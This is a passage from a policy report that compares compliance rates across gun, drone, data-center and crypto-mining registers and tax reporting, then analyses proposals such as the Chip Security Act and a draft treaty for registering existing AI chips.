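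Electricity use gives a better idea of how much mining there is. Miners use about 16 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 2 percent of Russia's demand, according to energy ministry figures in *Russia Crypto Mining Tax Revenues Lag Despite Rising Use* (2026). If a typical machine draws 3.5 kilowatts and runs all year, that would power roughly half a million machines. Officials could compare this number with the equipment register to estimate its coverage, without guessing how many people own the machines. The estimate would miss any machines whose electricity use the ministry did not recognize as mining.

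The tax service expected miners to owe about 567 million rubles ($7 million) for 2025, which is less than 0.04 rubles per kilowatt-hour of electricity used. Such a low figure is consistent with widespread evasion but doesn't prove it, because mining may not have been very profitable that year.

Some miners have also left the register. *Майнинг охладился* (2026), from the Russian technology news outlet CNews, reported that 65 percent of those removed between January and September 2026 had left voluntarily rather than for breaking the rules. They may have stopped mining or carried on without telling the tax service. The industry as a whole does not seem to have collapsed, since *Число майнинговых ферм в России выросло на 8%* (Sergeeva, 2026) reported that the number of mining farms grew by 8 percent between late July and September.

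#### Penalties and detection

Value the Markets' *Russia Proposes Strict Penalties for Illegal Cryptocurrency Mining* describes proposals under which unregistered miners could face fines of up to 1.5 million rubles or two years of compulsory labor. Serious cases, such as those involving large profits or organized crime, could bring five years in prison.

Mining machines are easier to detect than an unregistered rifle because they need constant power, but miners have found ways to disguise their activity. Many connect to residential power lines to avoid commercial rates. In July 2026, one mining-farm owner was left owing almost 5 million rubles after a court case over electricity with the state railway company, according to CNews' *Российский майнер чудом избежал тюрьмы из-за спора с РЖД* (2026). The owner narrowly avoided prison, and the state confiscated the farm's network equipment and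 a smartphone.

Like small operators, people with a public position and assets to lose sometimes risk hiding their mining equipment. CNews' *У депутата обнаружена нелегальная майнинг-ферма, замаскированная под пасеку* (2026) reported that a company founded by a politician in the Krasnoyarsk region had been illegally mining cryptocurrency in a forest, in a farm disguised as an apiary. The authorities froze the property of the politician and a business partner. We can't tell from this case how often such people take the risk.

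### Large firms, small operators and owners who are already breaking the law

These cases do not show that companies comply more than individuals. The EU's 35 percent rate is higher than the rates for assault weapons in New York or braced pistols, but about the same as some estimates for Connecticut and far below New Zealand's 95 percent for guns on police records. The duties also differ too much for a fair comparison. A data center that reported its water use did not risk losing its servers, and one that reported nothing faced no known penalty. A gun owner might have faced a felony charge either for failing to register or for registering a gun they could not lawfully own.

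Size seems a more promising explanation for compliance than whether the owner is a company, but the evidence is thin. In Ireland, where few sites reported, 14 of the 18 that did (78 percent) were larger than 2 megawatts. In Germany, where most sites reported, the share was 29 percent. This would fit a pattern in which large operators report first and smaller ones follow when a government makes more effort. But Ireland may just have larger data centers, or Germany's lower threshold may have brought in more small ones.

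The first Dutch round is consistent with this, since only three of the 80 sites were data centers that companies run for their own use, such as a bank's or a manufacturer's. For such a company, a data center is a sideline, and the people who run it may not keep up with data-center law. In Germany, however, the reporting rate was higher for companies' own data centers than for colocation sites.

Large operators may register their sites but withhold the details. The 27 percent of Dutch sites that withheld energy figures in 2025 accounted for 48 percent of the reported floor space, so on average they were about two and a half times as large as the other sites. A register that looked nearly complete by number of sites could therefore lack energy figures for half of the industry's floor space.

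Russia's register could cover much more of the country's mining than the 30 percent figure suggests. If 30 percent of miners have registered and each uses ten times as much electricity as an unregistered miner, registered miners would account for 81 percent of the electricity that miners use. Registered miners are probably larger on average, because large farms need a substantial power connection and are therefore hard to run unnoticed, but the published figures don't show how much larger.

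Owners who are already breaking another law have a reason not to register, because registration would expose them. A Russian cryptocurrency miner on a household power line would have to report machines that the government could match against the electricity bill, and a miner in a region that bans mining would be reporting an offense. Better reminders or an easier form would do little to persuade either miner. American gun owners who could not pass a background check were in a similar position.

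Some Russian miners also have machines that were imported through unofficial channels. The finance ministry was working with the customs service on an amnesty for this equipment in October 2025, according to Ultramining. Such an amnesty could persuade owners to register if their only offense was the import, but miners who are also stealing electricity would still have good reason not to.

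## Why owners complied or did not

Compliance ranged from about 1 percent to 95 percent in the cases with enough data to calculate a rate. The table lists the main cases and the conditions that might explain the difference.

| Case | Count | Stock estimates | Rate | Earlier records | What owners got | Penalty and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, firearms register, 2008 | 7.3 million | 7.3–15 million | 49–100% | List of licensed owners | Kept the gun | Up to ten years in prison; several provinces would not prosecute |
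| Canada, banned rifles, 2026 | 67,649 | 136,000–518,000 | 13–50% | For about 110,000 guns | About C$1,800 a gun | None for not declaring; amnesty still running |
| New York, 2014 | 44,485 | 1–4 million | 1–4% | Few | Kept the gun | Misdemeanor; 11 arrests reported |
| Connecticut, 2014 | 50,242 | 115,000–400,000 | 13–44% | Sales forms, 1994 register | Kept the gun | Felony; no searches |
| US braced pistols, 2023 | 255,162 | 3–10 million | 3–9% | None | Kept the brace, tax waived | Prosecution threatened; rule never actively enforced |
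| New Zealand, recorded guns, 2019 | 14,220 | 15,037 | 95% | For every gun | Up to 95% of list price | Police contacted each owner |
| New Zealand, other banned guns, 2019 | 51,000 | 51,000–225,000 | 23–100% | None | Up to 95% of list price | Prosecution possible after the amnesty |
| US hobby drones, 2016 | 342,000 owners | 427,000–853,000 owners | 40–80% | None | Lawful flight | Large fines on paper; mostly counseling |
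| EU data centers, 2024 | 608–770 sites | 1,100–2,800 sites | 28–55% | No complete list | Nothing | No known consequences |
| Russian crypto miners, 2025–26 | 5,500 miners | Not published | About 30% | Electricity use | Lawful mining | Fines and prison proposed |

The ranges leave out estimates of the stock that are smaller than the registered count, and a few extreme guesses, such as 40 million pistol braces. California and Quebec are missing because their published counts come from before the deadline or before officials had processed most applications. Illinois is missing because the rate usually given for it compares people who declared guns with everyone who holds a firearm card.

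### Limits of the comparison

Ten rows are not many for testing seven explanations, and almost any theory will fit some of them. No government assigned its rule at random, and the conditions occurred together. In New Zealand, for instance, the records, the telephone calls and the payments all applied to the same owners.

Many of the stock estimates also came from parties to the dispute. Most of the high totals came from the gun industry and gun-rights groups, which had reason to want the laws to look ignored. Officials had reason to want compliance to look high. The ATF chose the lowest of its figures for braces, and the FAA decided for itself how much of its drone gap was non-compliance.

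Some sources also give compliance rates without the totals behind them. An essay on The Truth About Guns, a gun-rights site, put compliance at 15 percent in Connecticut and 5 percent in New York, without giving the number of guns registered or the number that should have been in either state. The Connecticut figure is close to the bottom of the range of estimates for that state.

Comparisons between similar places, particularly Connecticut with New York and British Columbia with Alberta, deserve more weight than the table as a whole. The explanations below are ordered roughly from best to worst supported, and the evidence for the first two is much stronger than for the rest. Legal ways to avoid registering come last because they reduce registrations without reducing compliance.

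### Records that identify the owner

The evidence from New Zealand's recorded guns most clearly supports this explanation. The country's new registry also fits, since the regulator has a list of license holders and about 70 percent of them had registered almost two years before the deadline. Connecticut's owners, who had filled in state sales forms, registered far more readily than New York's.

The law professor Nicholas Johnson anticipated something like the New Zealand result in *Imagining Gun Control in America* (2008). He argued that American gun laws fail because of the vast stock of guns already in people's hands, which he called the "remainder problem", and the owners' "defiance impulse". But he allowed that confiscation would be easy to imagine if the country had only 30,000 guns and the government knew where they were. New Zealand's list of 15,037 guns is about as close to that as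 any real case has come.

Canada in 2026 is the main case against the idea that owners comply when the government already has a record of what they own. The government could name the owners of about 110,000 of the banned guns. Individuals declared at most about 61 percent of these, and that assumes every gun they declared was one of the 110,000. The final deadline had not passed, so some of the remaining owners may still comply, but a record and an offer of money were not enough to get all of them to come forward early.

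The New Zealand comparison is also weaker than it looks, because nobody knows whether owners of unrecorded guns complied less. We therefore can't be sure how much records help from the gun cases alone.

#### Evidence from income tax

Tax researchers have better data, because auditors can check what a person should have reported. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. Auditors thoroughly examined the returns of a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The following year, randomly chosen people in both groups got letters threatening an audit.

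In Denmark, third parties such as employers and banks report 95 percent of all income to the tax authority. The working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* put evasion at 0.3 percent for that income and 37 percent for income that only the taxpayer reported. These rates imply that Danes evaded tax on about 2 percent of all income, and that nearly nine-tenths of the evasion involved the 5 percent that nobody else reported. The researchers concluded that Danes' low evasion had more to do with the difficulty of cheating than with moral reluctance, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*.

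The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), finds the same pattern. The table includes the misreporting rates from its *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024).

| Income | Share evaded or misreported |
|---|---|
| Denmark, reported by a third party | 0.3% |
| Denmark, reported only by the taxpayer | 37% |
| US, third-party reporting and withholding (wages) | 1% |
| US, substantial third-party reporting only (such as pensions and interest) | 6% |
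| US, little or no third-party reporting (such as sole proprietors' income) | 55% |

The American rates are shares of income, not of people, and include a statistical adjustment for evasion that auditors missed. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) explains that the agency measured the rates on returns for 2014 to 2016 and assumed that behavior had not changed since. The agency had planned to publish its next estimate in the fall of 2025 (Bell, *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount*, 2026), but had still not done so by mid-November 2026 (EconoTimes, *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*, 2026).

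Withholding also seems to increase compliance, though wages may differ from pensions and interest in ways other than withholding. The employer sends the tax to the government before the worker is paid, so the worker has to do very little to comply. The closest equivalent in the registration cases is the FAA's abandoned idea of having shops register each drone buyer.

Even the Danish study randomized only audits and letters, not third-party reporting of income, which matters most here. A sole proprietor has to work out expenses and can make honest mistakes, and people who want to hide income may seek out work that pays in cash. Differences like these must explain some of the gap between 0.3 and 37 percent, but it would be surprising if they explained all of it, because the gap is more than a hundredfold.

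#### Why tax is an imperfect analogy

Sales records are less useful for checking who owns a rifle or a machine than employers' wage reports are for checking tax returns. Employers report wages every year, soon after paying them, but a sales record may be a decade old, and the buyer may have since sold or scrapped the item. A tax authority can also compare an employer's report with the worker's own return and ask about any mismatch. If a gun owner sends in nothing, officials have no declaration to compare with the old sales record, unless they also require people without guns to declare that they have none, as New Zealand does.

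The motives also differ. People who underreport income do it to save money, and they don't expect the government to take away their job if they declare the income. Registering a gun usually costs little, but the owner worries about what officials might do with the list later. A record that makes cheating difficult could still get such an owner to comply, but tax data can't show how strong that worry is.

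### The chance of getting caught

The Danish letters are the only randomized evidence on any of these explanations. Letters warning of a likely audit brought in substantial extra revenue, according to the NBER summary. They did not change the law or the penalty, so the effect must have come from what people believed about their chance of getting caught. No government in the table tried such letters with a register, although an adviser to Connecticut's governor said that the state was able to write to buyers.

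Connecticut and New York fit this explanation reasonably well. Connecticut threatened a felony charge and gave no hint of leniency before the deadline, while many New York sheriffs openly disliked the law. In Canada, owners in British Columbia declared more than twice as large a share of their banned guns as owners in Alberta, where the provincial government was obstructing the program.

The maximum penalty explains much less. Drone owners risked three years in prison in theory, but the FAA almost never punished anyone for failing to register, and 40 to 80 percent registered anyway. European data centers faced no known consequences, yet they complied at a higher rate than New York's gun owners. Russia's crypto miners use so much electricity that officials have a way to find them, but only about 30 percent seem to have registered, so being detectable isn't enough to ensure compliance either.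 Miners who are stealing power may have more to fear from registering than from waiting.

Canada's requirement to register handguns, in force since 1934, is another serious duty that had limited effect. Handguns kept at home seldom come to anyone's attention. Mauser reported in 2001 that the national police unofficially thought ordinary Canadians had at least as many unregistered handguns as registered ones, and that a former firearms officer in British Columbia put the number at two or three times as many. These estimates imply compliance of at most 50 percent, or between 25 and 33 percent on the officer's figures, after more than 60 years. They are guesses passed on by an opponent of registration, but they come from people who ran the system.

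### What registering gave the owner

Canadian gun shops, which could not sell their banned rifles to anyone else, claimed government compensation for more guns than all individual owners together declared. People also register willingly when they want what registration allows, as Americans did with short-barreled rifles once Congress cut the tax on them to zero.

But the ATF had offered braced-pistol owners much the same thing in 2023, and they applied to register less than a tenth of their guns. New York let owners keep their rifles if they registered them, and they registered an even smaller share. Many Canadians turned down about C$1,800 a gun. Data-center operators got nothing for reporting, yet somewhere between a quarter and half of them reported.

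Owners have more reason to register an item if they need to use it where other people can see it, sell it through a shop or show it to an insurer. Those who can keep it without permission gain little from registering. The Connecticut dealer, for example, registered in order to keep shooting at a range. A collector who kept a rifle in a safe had less reason to register, and may have responded quite differently to the same law. This is a guess, because none of the published counts separate owners by how they use their guns.

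Payment probably mattered more in New Zealand than the table can show. After the ban, owners could lawfully keep a gun only if they altered it or got an endorsement, so money was the main thing the government offered them. But nobody ran a similar handover without payment for comparison.

### Doubt about whether the law would last

Braced pistols are the strongest example of owners having a reason to wait, because courts began protecting some owners before the deadline. Politics gave Canadian long-gun owners a similar reason. Provinces announced that they would not prosecute, and the party that took office in 2006 had promised to scrap the register.

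Canada's 2026 declaration is harder to explain. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the challenge to the ban shortly before declarations closed, and a late rush of declarations followed, even though the pending case should have encouraged owners to hold off. Perhaps these owners declared to keep their options open, since they could still withdraw before collection.

New York's compliance rate was as low as the rate for braced pistols, although no court had suspended New York's requirement. Compliance with the drone rule was good even though the rule was under challenge almost from the start, probably because a hobbyist would have lost only five minutes and $5 if the rule was struck down. Doubt about whether a rule will survive in court seems to matter most when registering is hard to undo, as it is for someone who gives the police a list of rifles and can't be sure of getting it back.

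### Fear of confiscation

Owners who fear that a register will help officials take their guns can point to real examples. In late 2013, a few months before the deadline for New York State's new gun register, a gun blog began publishing letters in which New York City officials demanded that registered owners give up rifles and shotguns holding more than five rounds. Reason's *How Government Officials Doom Gun Registration Laws* reports that officials had enforced the city's years-old law only occasionally, and argues that the letters encouraged people to defy the state register too.

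Canada has a longer history of restricting guns after registering them. Owners had to register fully automatic guns from 1951, and in 1977 Parliament prohibited them. Existing owners could keep theirs, but the state would take the guns without compensation when the owners died, as Mauser recounts. When the government banned more rifles in 2020, it could identify the owners only of those already registered. But Canada also registered all firearms during the Second World War and stopped in 1945 because the national police did not find the records useful, though officials had by then taken guns from people they classed as dangerous aliens.

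Owners' fear that registration will lead to confiscation or new restrictions is reasonable, but it explains little about which cases went well. Connecticut's gun owners had much the same fear as New York's, yet registered about six times as many guns per resident. In New Zealand, the government had already announced that it was taking the guns, and nearly all owners of recorded guns still came forward. German data-center operators had the most reason to expect new restrictions, yet they reported at the highest rate in Europe.

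Fear of confiscation may do better at explaining why American gun registers have lower compliance rates than the drone register, since nobody expected the FAA to collect people's drones. Johnson's defiance impulse would predict the same difference, because it depends on owners believing guns are uniquely useful. But drones were also cheaper and quicker to register, and their owners had not been through a decades-long political fight.

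### Awareness and effort

Registering a drone took about five minutes, and roughly 10,000 hobbyists a day did so while the FAA was refunding the fee. Some data-center operators had trouble uploading their reports. In Canada, Mauser expected the unregistered to include people who had never heard of the rule, people who would not get around to it, and people who refused.

Connecticut required far more paperwork than New York and still received more registrations, which is the main evidence against the idea that paperwork keeps owners from registering. Paperwork seems more likely to determine whether owners comply when they don't much mind the register.

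Public support for a register is also a poor guide to how many owners will comply. Mauser and a colleague asked about 1,500 Canadians in 1995 whether all firearms should be registered, and 84 percent agreed. Support fell to 50 percent when the interviewers mentioned a cost of $500 million. Quebec had the highest support of any region before the cost was mentioned, at 94 percent. Yet when Quebec set up its own register two decades later, owners had registered less than a fifth of the expected guns three weeks before the deadline. Most of the people who supported registration in 1995 presumably owned no guns.

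### Lawful ways out

New Yorkers could legally avoid registering a rifle by removing a few features, and owners of braced pistols could do so by taking off the brace. Neither group had to tell anyone, which must partly explain the low registration counts in both cases.

Sales and moves out of state can't fully explain why New Yorkers registered so few guns. Connecticut's owners could also sell their guns through a dealer or move them out of the state, and they still registered many more. Some New York owners also told reporters that they or their friends were ignoring the law.

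New Zealand allowed alterations too, but it sent owners to approved gunsmiths, so the police could include the altered guns in their total.

### The claim that registers capture one gun in six

Gun-rights writers often cite a general rule that owners register only about a sixth of the guns they are required to. J. D. Tuccille, an editor at Reason, wrote that registries "usually achieve only about one-sixth compliance" and credited the estimate to Mauser. Workman asked Mauser about it by email and traced it to a footnote in Mauser's 2007 report on the Canadian registry (Workman 2020, *Canada Watch*). The footnote is more cautious, referring to "some evidence from a number of countries" and giving five examples.

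| Example | Registered | Stock | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1796 | Not given | Known guns | About 17% |
| West Germany, 1972 | 3.2 million | 17–20 million, government estimate | 16–19% |
| England, 1980s, some shotguns | 50,000 | 300,000 imported | 17% |
| Canada, 1991, military-style rifles | Not given | Guns imported | About 12% |
| New Jersey, assault weapons | Fewer than 2,000 | At least 100,000 | Under 2% |

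Three of the footnote's five compliance rates are close to a sixth, and New Jersey's is far below that. One of the five comes from an eighteenth-century colonial register. The English and Canadian rates are registrations divided by imports. Those imports include guns that had since broken, left the country or gone to places the law did not cover, so the true rates were probably higher. The footnote gives no reason for choosing these five, and for at least some of them it relies on a 1992 book by David Kopel.

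The footnote also omits the Canadian registry, which was the subject of the report. Mauser, the registry's best-known opponent, estimated in that report that Canadians had 12 to 15 million guns and had registered 7.1 million by late 2006, or 47 to 59 percent. That is about three times the share that people now attribute to him.

A compliance rate of one sixth is plausible for Connecticut, though near the bottom of the range, and for Quebec just before its deadline. Compliance was much lower in New York and under the brace rule. The rates for Canada's long-gun program and American drones were well above a sixth on every estimate in the table, and even the rate for New Zealand's unrecorded guns was at least 23 percent. Gun Digest, a magazine for gun owners, suggested that American compliance may have peaked with Illinois's handgun register in the 1970s, at about 25 percent of owners. It took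 the figure from Don Kates, a lawyer and criminologist who was critical of gun control.

The rule would have overestimated compliance in New York and underestimated it in New Zealand. For a million New York assault weapons, it predicts about 167,000 registrations, nearly four times what the state received. For New Zealand's recorded guns, it predicts about 2,500, but the police accounted for 14,220.

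## Proposals to register AI chips already sold

For about a year, the United States required owners of the largest groups of AI chips to report them. Congress is now close to passing a bill that would let officials keep a record of advanced chips abroad. Researchers have proposed registers that would cover most of the world's AI chips, including those already running.

### Why governments might want a register

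Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips, so a government that knows who has the chips has some idea of who could train one. The survey *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of looking for secret data centers. A developer could spread training across many sites, and a hidden site may be hard to find, but only a few companies make the chips.

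Aarne and Petrie (2025) give more specific reasons for a register in *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". The guarantees would come from a proposed security processor, sealed in with each AI chip, that could prove how the owner had used the chip or block forbidden uses. Inspectors would need to know who had a chip to check it for tampering, and officials would need to know whose chips were involved if somebody broke a rule. A register would also make it harder to stockpile older chips, which lack the processor, for a forbidden project.

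American lawmakers mostly have a narrower aim, which is to stop people smuggling chips to China in breach of US export controls.

A register that started with new sales would miss every chip now in use, though its coverage could rise quickly. If the computing power sold doubled each year, then after one year the register would cover half of all the computing power ever sold, and after three years 88 percent. But owners of the older chips could still do as much with them as before.

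How much it matters if a register omits chips already sold depends on the register's purpose. A government worried about smuggling of the newest chips could reasonably start with new sales. The omission would be a much bigger problem for a ban on large training runs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superhuman AI, has published a draft treaty that would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, somewhat less than developers used for models near the leading edge in mid-2025. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), 1,000 H100s could complete such a run in 12 days. The world has far more than 1,000 H100s, so this ban would fail if the register left out even a small share of them.

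### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, covered chips already in use. Companies, individuals and other organizations had to report any large computing cluster they acquired, developed or possessed, including its location and total computing power. A cluster is a group of chips connected to work on the same task. The initial threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,000 to 100,000 H100s depending on the precision of the arithmetic, so few if any owners would have crossed it in 2023.

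In September 2024, the Cambridge researcher Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that American companies already had to notify the government about large data centers (Belfield, 2024). Belfield suggested adding usage reports, audits and eventually inspections. That month the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it on January 20, 2025.

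Officials do not appear to have published how many clusters owners reported, so the compliance rate cannot be calculated. Only a few very large companies would have had to report, so even full compliance would be weak evidence of how a university or a small cloud provider would respond to a lower threshold.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would apply to chips abroad. The version introduced in May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced chips have location verification before they are exported, according to the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*Chip Security Act 2025*, 2025).

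A later version gives the department a year and more methods to choose from. Representative Huizenga of Michigan offered it in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defense bill, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The department could accept regular inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be, or a statement from a reliable company, such as an American cloud provider, that it could account for all of them. It could also accept a "ping" system, in which a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply to work out the farthest away the chip could be.

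#### Chips that companies have already exported

The June 2026 text excludes chips in the United States. For chips abroad, the main requirement applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It would therefore probably not cover a chip that left the United States in 2024 and has stayed with the same foreign owner. It could apply if the owner sold the chip, much as buying a gun in New Zealand brings forward its registration.

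Both versions of the bill would also allow something close to a register. The department could verify who owns an exported chip and where it is, and keep a record of each chip's location and current user. This power does not seem to be limited to future exports.

The department might still have trouble filling in the record for older chips. The 2025 version let it demand information from anyone who had received permission to export a chip, which would include past exporters. The 2026 version extends the duty to companies that design, make, sell, distribute or guard the chips, but only for a chip "being exported" or transferred. Under a strict reading, officials could list a chip exported years ago but would have no new way to make anyone say where it is. A court or the department might read the clause more broadly, since it also mentions the users of chips located outside the United States.

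The record is also optional. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that it should be compulsory, because inspectors could later use it to verify a treaty. Rehman also points out that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than surprise inspections. An owner who knew the date could move chips before the inspectors arrived, or borrow some to fill the gaps.

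#### Whether the tracking would work on older chips

The June text does not require any location check that needs new hardware, so a check could possibly be added to older chips through software. Scher and Thiergart thought ping-based tracking might work without replacing hardware, but expected it to take two to four years to develop. They were unsure whether current chips could protect the secret key that each would use to identify itself. Anyone who extracted the key could make a chip in one country appear to be answering from another.

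The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, later said that Nvidia's own staff had privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. It is unclear from Foster's account whether the staff meant chips that customers already have.

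#### Status in December 2026

In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). By July, senators planned to include it in a package of changes to their defense bill, along with two bills restricting sales to China of AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Office of Senator Jim Banks, a leading supporter of the bill, reposted the news report describing this plan, *Tech* (2026).

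On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for adding the chip bills to the defense package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that Scott's was the last approval needed and that congressional leaders expected to release the package within days. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the act has a good chance of becoming law. It had not become law as of December 5, and the final text could treat older exports differently from the June version.

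### Registers that would start with existing chips

Researchers have been more willing than lawmakers to include chips that owners already have.

| Measure | Who would have to report | Chips already in use | Smallest holding covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | Anyone with a large cluster | Covered | About 50,000–100,000 H100s | Revoked January 2025 |
| Chip Security Act, June 2026 text | Exporters and others who handle the chips | Abroad, mainly when they change hands; excluded in the US | One advanced data-center chip | Not yet law |
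| Scher and Thiergart's registry | Owners and data-center operators | Covered | No minimum given | Research proposal |
| Aarne and Petrie's census | Mainly chip makers at first | Covered | "Comparatively low" | Research proposal |
| Draft treaty | Governments, using reports from owners | Covered | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Research proposal |

In the simplest version Scher and Thiergart describe, owners and data-center operators would tell a central regulator which chips they have and where, and would update the entry when they sold one. The survey rates this as highly feasible in under a year, assuming governments are strongly committed to an agreement. The rating is a rough estimate of how soon a government could have the system ready and does not predict how many owners would register their chips.

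Inspectors could check the entries by counting chips and comparing their unique identifiers with the register. They could also compare a site's electricity use with what the declared chips should draw. Unexplained extra use would suggest undeclared chips, though the comparison is less reliable at sites that mix old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary computers.

#### A census from makers' records

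Aarne and Petrie propose a "census" of existing chips. It would start from chip makers' records and any registers governments already have, so officials would have a list before they contacted any owners. Inspectors would then visit owners at random to check that they still had their chips and had not combined them into an unregistered cluster. Some owners might later have to send chips back to have a security processor added.

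The two researchers expect that such a census could "obtain very high coverage relatively easily". They reason that a fairly small number of multinational companies own the vast majority of the chips, keep them in a limited number of large data centers, and already have to keep records because of export controls. They give no figure for the coverage they expect.

Aarne and Petrie are less optimistic about governments. A state that wanted a secret data center could press companies in its territory to falsify their records, and the falsification would be hard to prove through the census. They think the amount of computing power left unaccounted for could still be reduced to about what is available from other loosely controlled sources, such as gaming chips.

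Gaming chips make it hard to define which chips owners should have to register. Nvidia's best ones are not dramatically weaker than its data-center chips for AI work, but millions of ordinary consumers own gaming chips. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt them and watch for bulk purchases. A census could then cover the chips the law defines as relevant very well but miss somewhat more of the chips that someone could use for AI work.

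Belfield suggests another way to get existing owners to cooperate. Governments could let AI developers build up large numbers of the newest chips only if the developers submitted to oversight. Gun owners could usually keep what they had and buy nothing more, but an AI company that stopped buying chips would soon fall behind.

#### The draft treaty's 120-day inventory

The draft treaty sets the most demanding deadline. Each country would have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to find every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power or memory. It would give an international body a list of the chips' locations, types, quantities and connections, with serial numbers where available, and update the list at least every 90 days.

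Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any individuals would have to report. But many fairly small organizations would. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would count as a cluster if they were in the same building, and so would a single rack of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips.

Scher and colleagues anticipated some of the ways that owners of rifles and braced pistols lawfully avoided registering them. Their draft forbids countries from splitting up clusters to avoid the threshold. Without that rule, the owner of those three servers could disconnect one and move it to another building, leaving only 16 H100s at the first address. Broken chips would also count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction, so an owner could not account for missing chips just by reporting that they had failed.

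Registering chips under this treaty would have serious consequences for their owners. The largest data centers could mostly stay where they were, privately owned but monitored. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips to a monitored facility and use them remotely. The draft allows governments to buy the chips, much as Canada and New Zealand offered money for guns, or to offer benefits such as subsidized electricity.

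### How difficulty grows as clusters shrink

Scher and colleagues expect large clusters to be easy to find and small ones to be hard to find. The table combines their comments with the timetable in an appendix to the draft. The last column shows how useful they think sales and supply-chain records would be to authorities in each country.

| Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | Difficulty of finding it | Registered by | Time to complete a banned training run | Sales records |
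|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | Day 1 | 3 hours | Very useful |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 | 1 day | Very useful |
| 1,000 | Unclear | Day 10 | 12 days | Very useful |
| 100 | Perhaps quite difficult below this size | Day 100 | 117 days | Somewhat useful |
| 16 | Probably challenging | Year 2 | 2 years | Somewhat useful |
| 1 | Not attempted | Never | 32 years | Not used |

A data center with 100,000 H100s uses about 130 megawatts, according to Scher and Thiergart, and needs power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see. A hundred H100s would need around 130 kilowatts, which could easily go unnoticed in the electricity use of an office building or factory. To find clusters that small, authorities would have to rely more on owners' reports, payments, informants and undercover operations.

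The researchers also trust sales records least for small clusters, so the draft depends most on voluntary reporting from the owners officials are least able to identify.

The appendix's timetable conflicts with the treaty's own deadline. Article V gives countries 120 days to inventory every covered cluster, but under the appendix's timetable, they would still be tracking down clusters of between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents in the second year, long after owners had to report them. The researchers therefore seem to expect many small owners to miss the deadline, or at least expect officials to need that long to be confident that owners had met it.

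They consider this tolerable because the biggest clusters contain most of the chips. In their projection, authorities register most chips quickly but take longer to register most clusters, so coverage of chips would be high while the compliance rate among owners was still low. The projection assumes that AI cluster sizes follow a mathematical curve, which the researchers fitted to data on known AI supercomputers. If the data missed many small clusters, or large secret ones, the true coverage would be lower.

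The small clusters also matter less individually, since 16 H100s would take two years to complete a banned training run. They could matter more if a developer managed to combine many of them over the internet. Scher and Thiergart worry about this kind of distributed training and think inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centers if governments ban large runs.

### Who has the chips

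#### Concentration

Everyone who proposes a register assumes that a few companies own most AI chips, but the proposals contain little data on who those companies are or how many chips each one owns. Belfield thought in 2024 that governments could focus on the five to ten biggest companies, but that estimate was for developers of leading models, not all chip owners.

In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart put the number of high-performance AI chips in the world in the low millions, and cited an estimate of about 500 data centers with a capacity above 10 megawatts. Ten megawatts would power roughly 7,700 H100s. Many of those sites would have contained ordinary computers, so the number with that many AI chips was presumably well below 500. Companies have built a great deal since then, so there will now be more chips and more data centers of that size.

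If those figures were even roughly right, officials could have visited every large site in the world within a year or so, which was never possible for officials registering guns. But a list of buildings would not show which tenants own the chips in colocation sites.

#### Serial numbers and sales records

Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip makers such as Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Huawei, smaller specialists such as Cerebras and Groq, and server makers including Dell, HPE, Supermicro and Lenovo. Officials would then compare the buyers with the clusters that owners had declared. Governments should also be able to trace their own universities' purchases easily.

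Officials would have to link records from different sellers to trace the chips. If Nvidia sells chips to a server company, Nvidia's invoice may name only that company, and officials would need the server company's records to find the customer. The customer may have resold the server since, and officials could then trace it only if someone had kept a record of that sale and each later one.

Serial numbers would help officials follow a particular chip through these sales and recognize it during an inspection. The draft treaty requires them only "where available", and none of the proposals shows how completely resellers record them. If a record without serial numbers showed that a company bought 800 chips, officials could still ask the company to account for that many, but the record would not show whether the chips they inspected were the same ones.

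Makers might also be able to locate chips through software updates. Scher and colleagues say that current chips have no suitable tracking software, and that owners could refuse to install any that was developed. They suggest bundling it with important security fixes, so that owners who refused the update would leave their systems vulnerable. They expect this to work better on individuals than on governments.

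#### Smuggled chips

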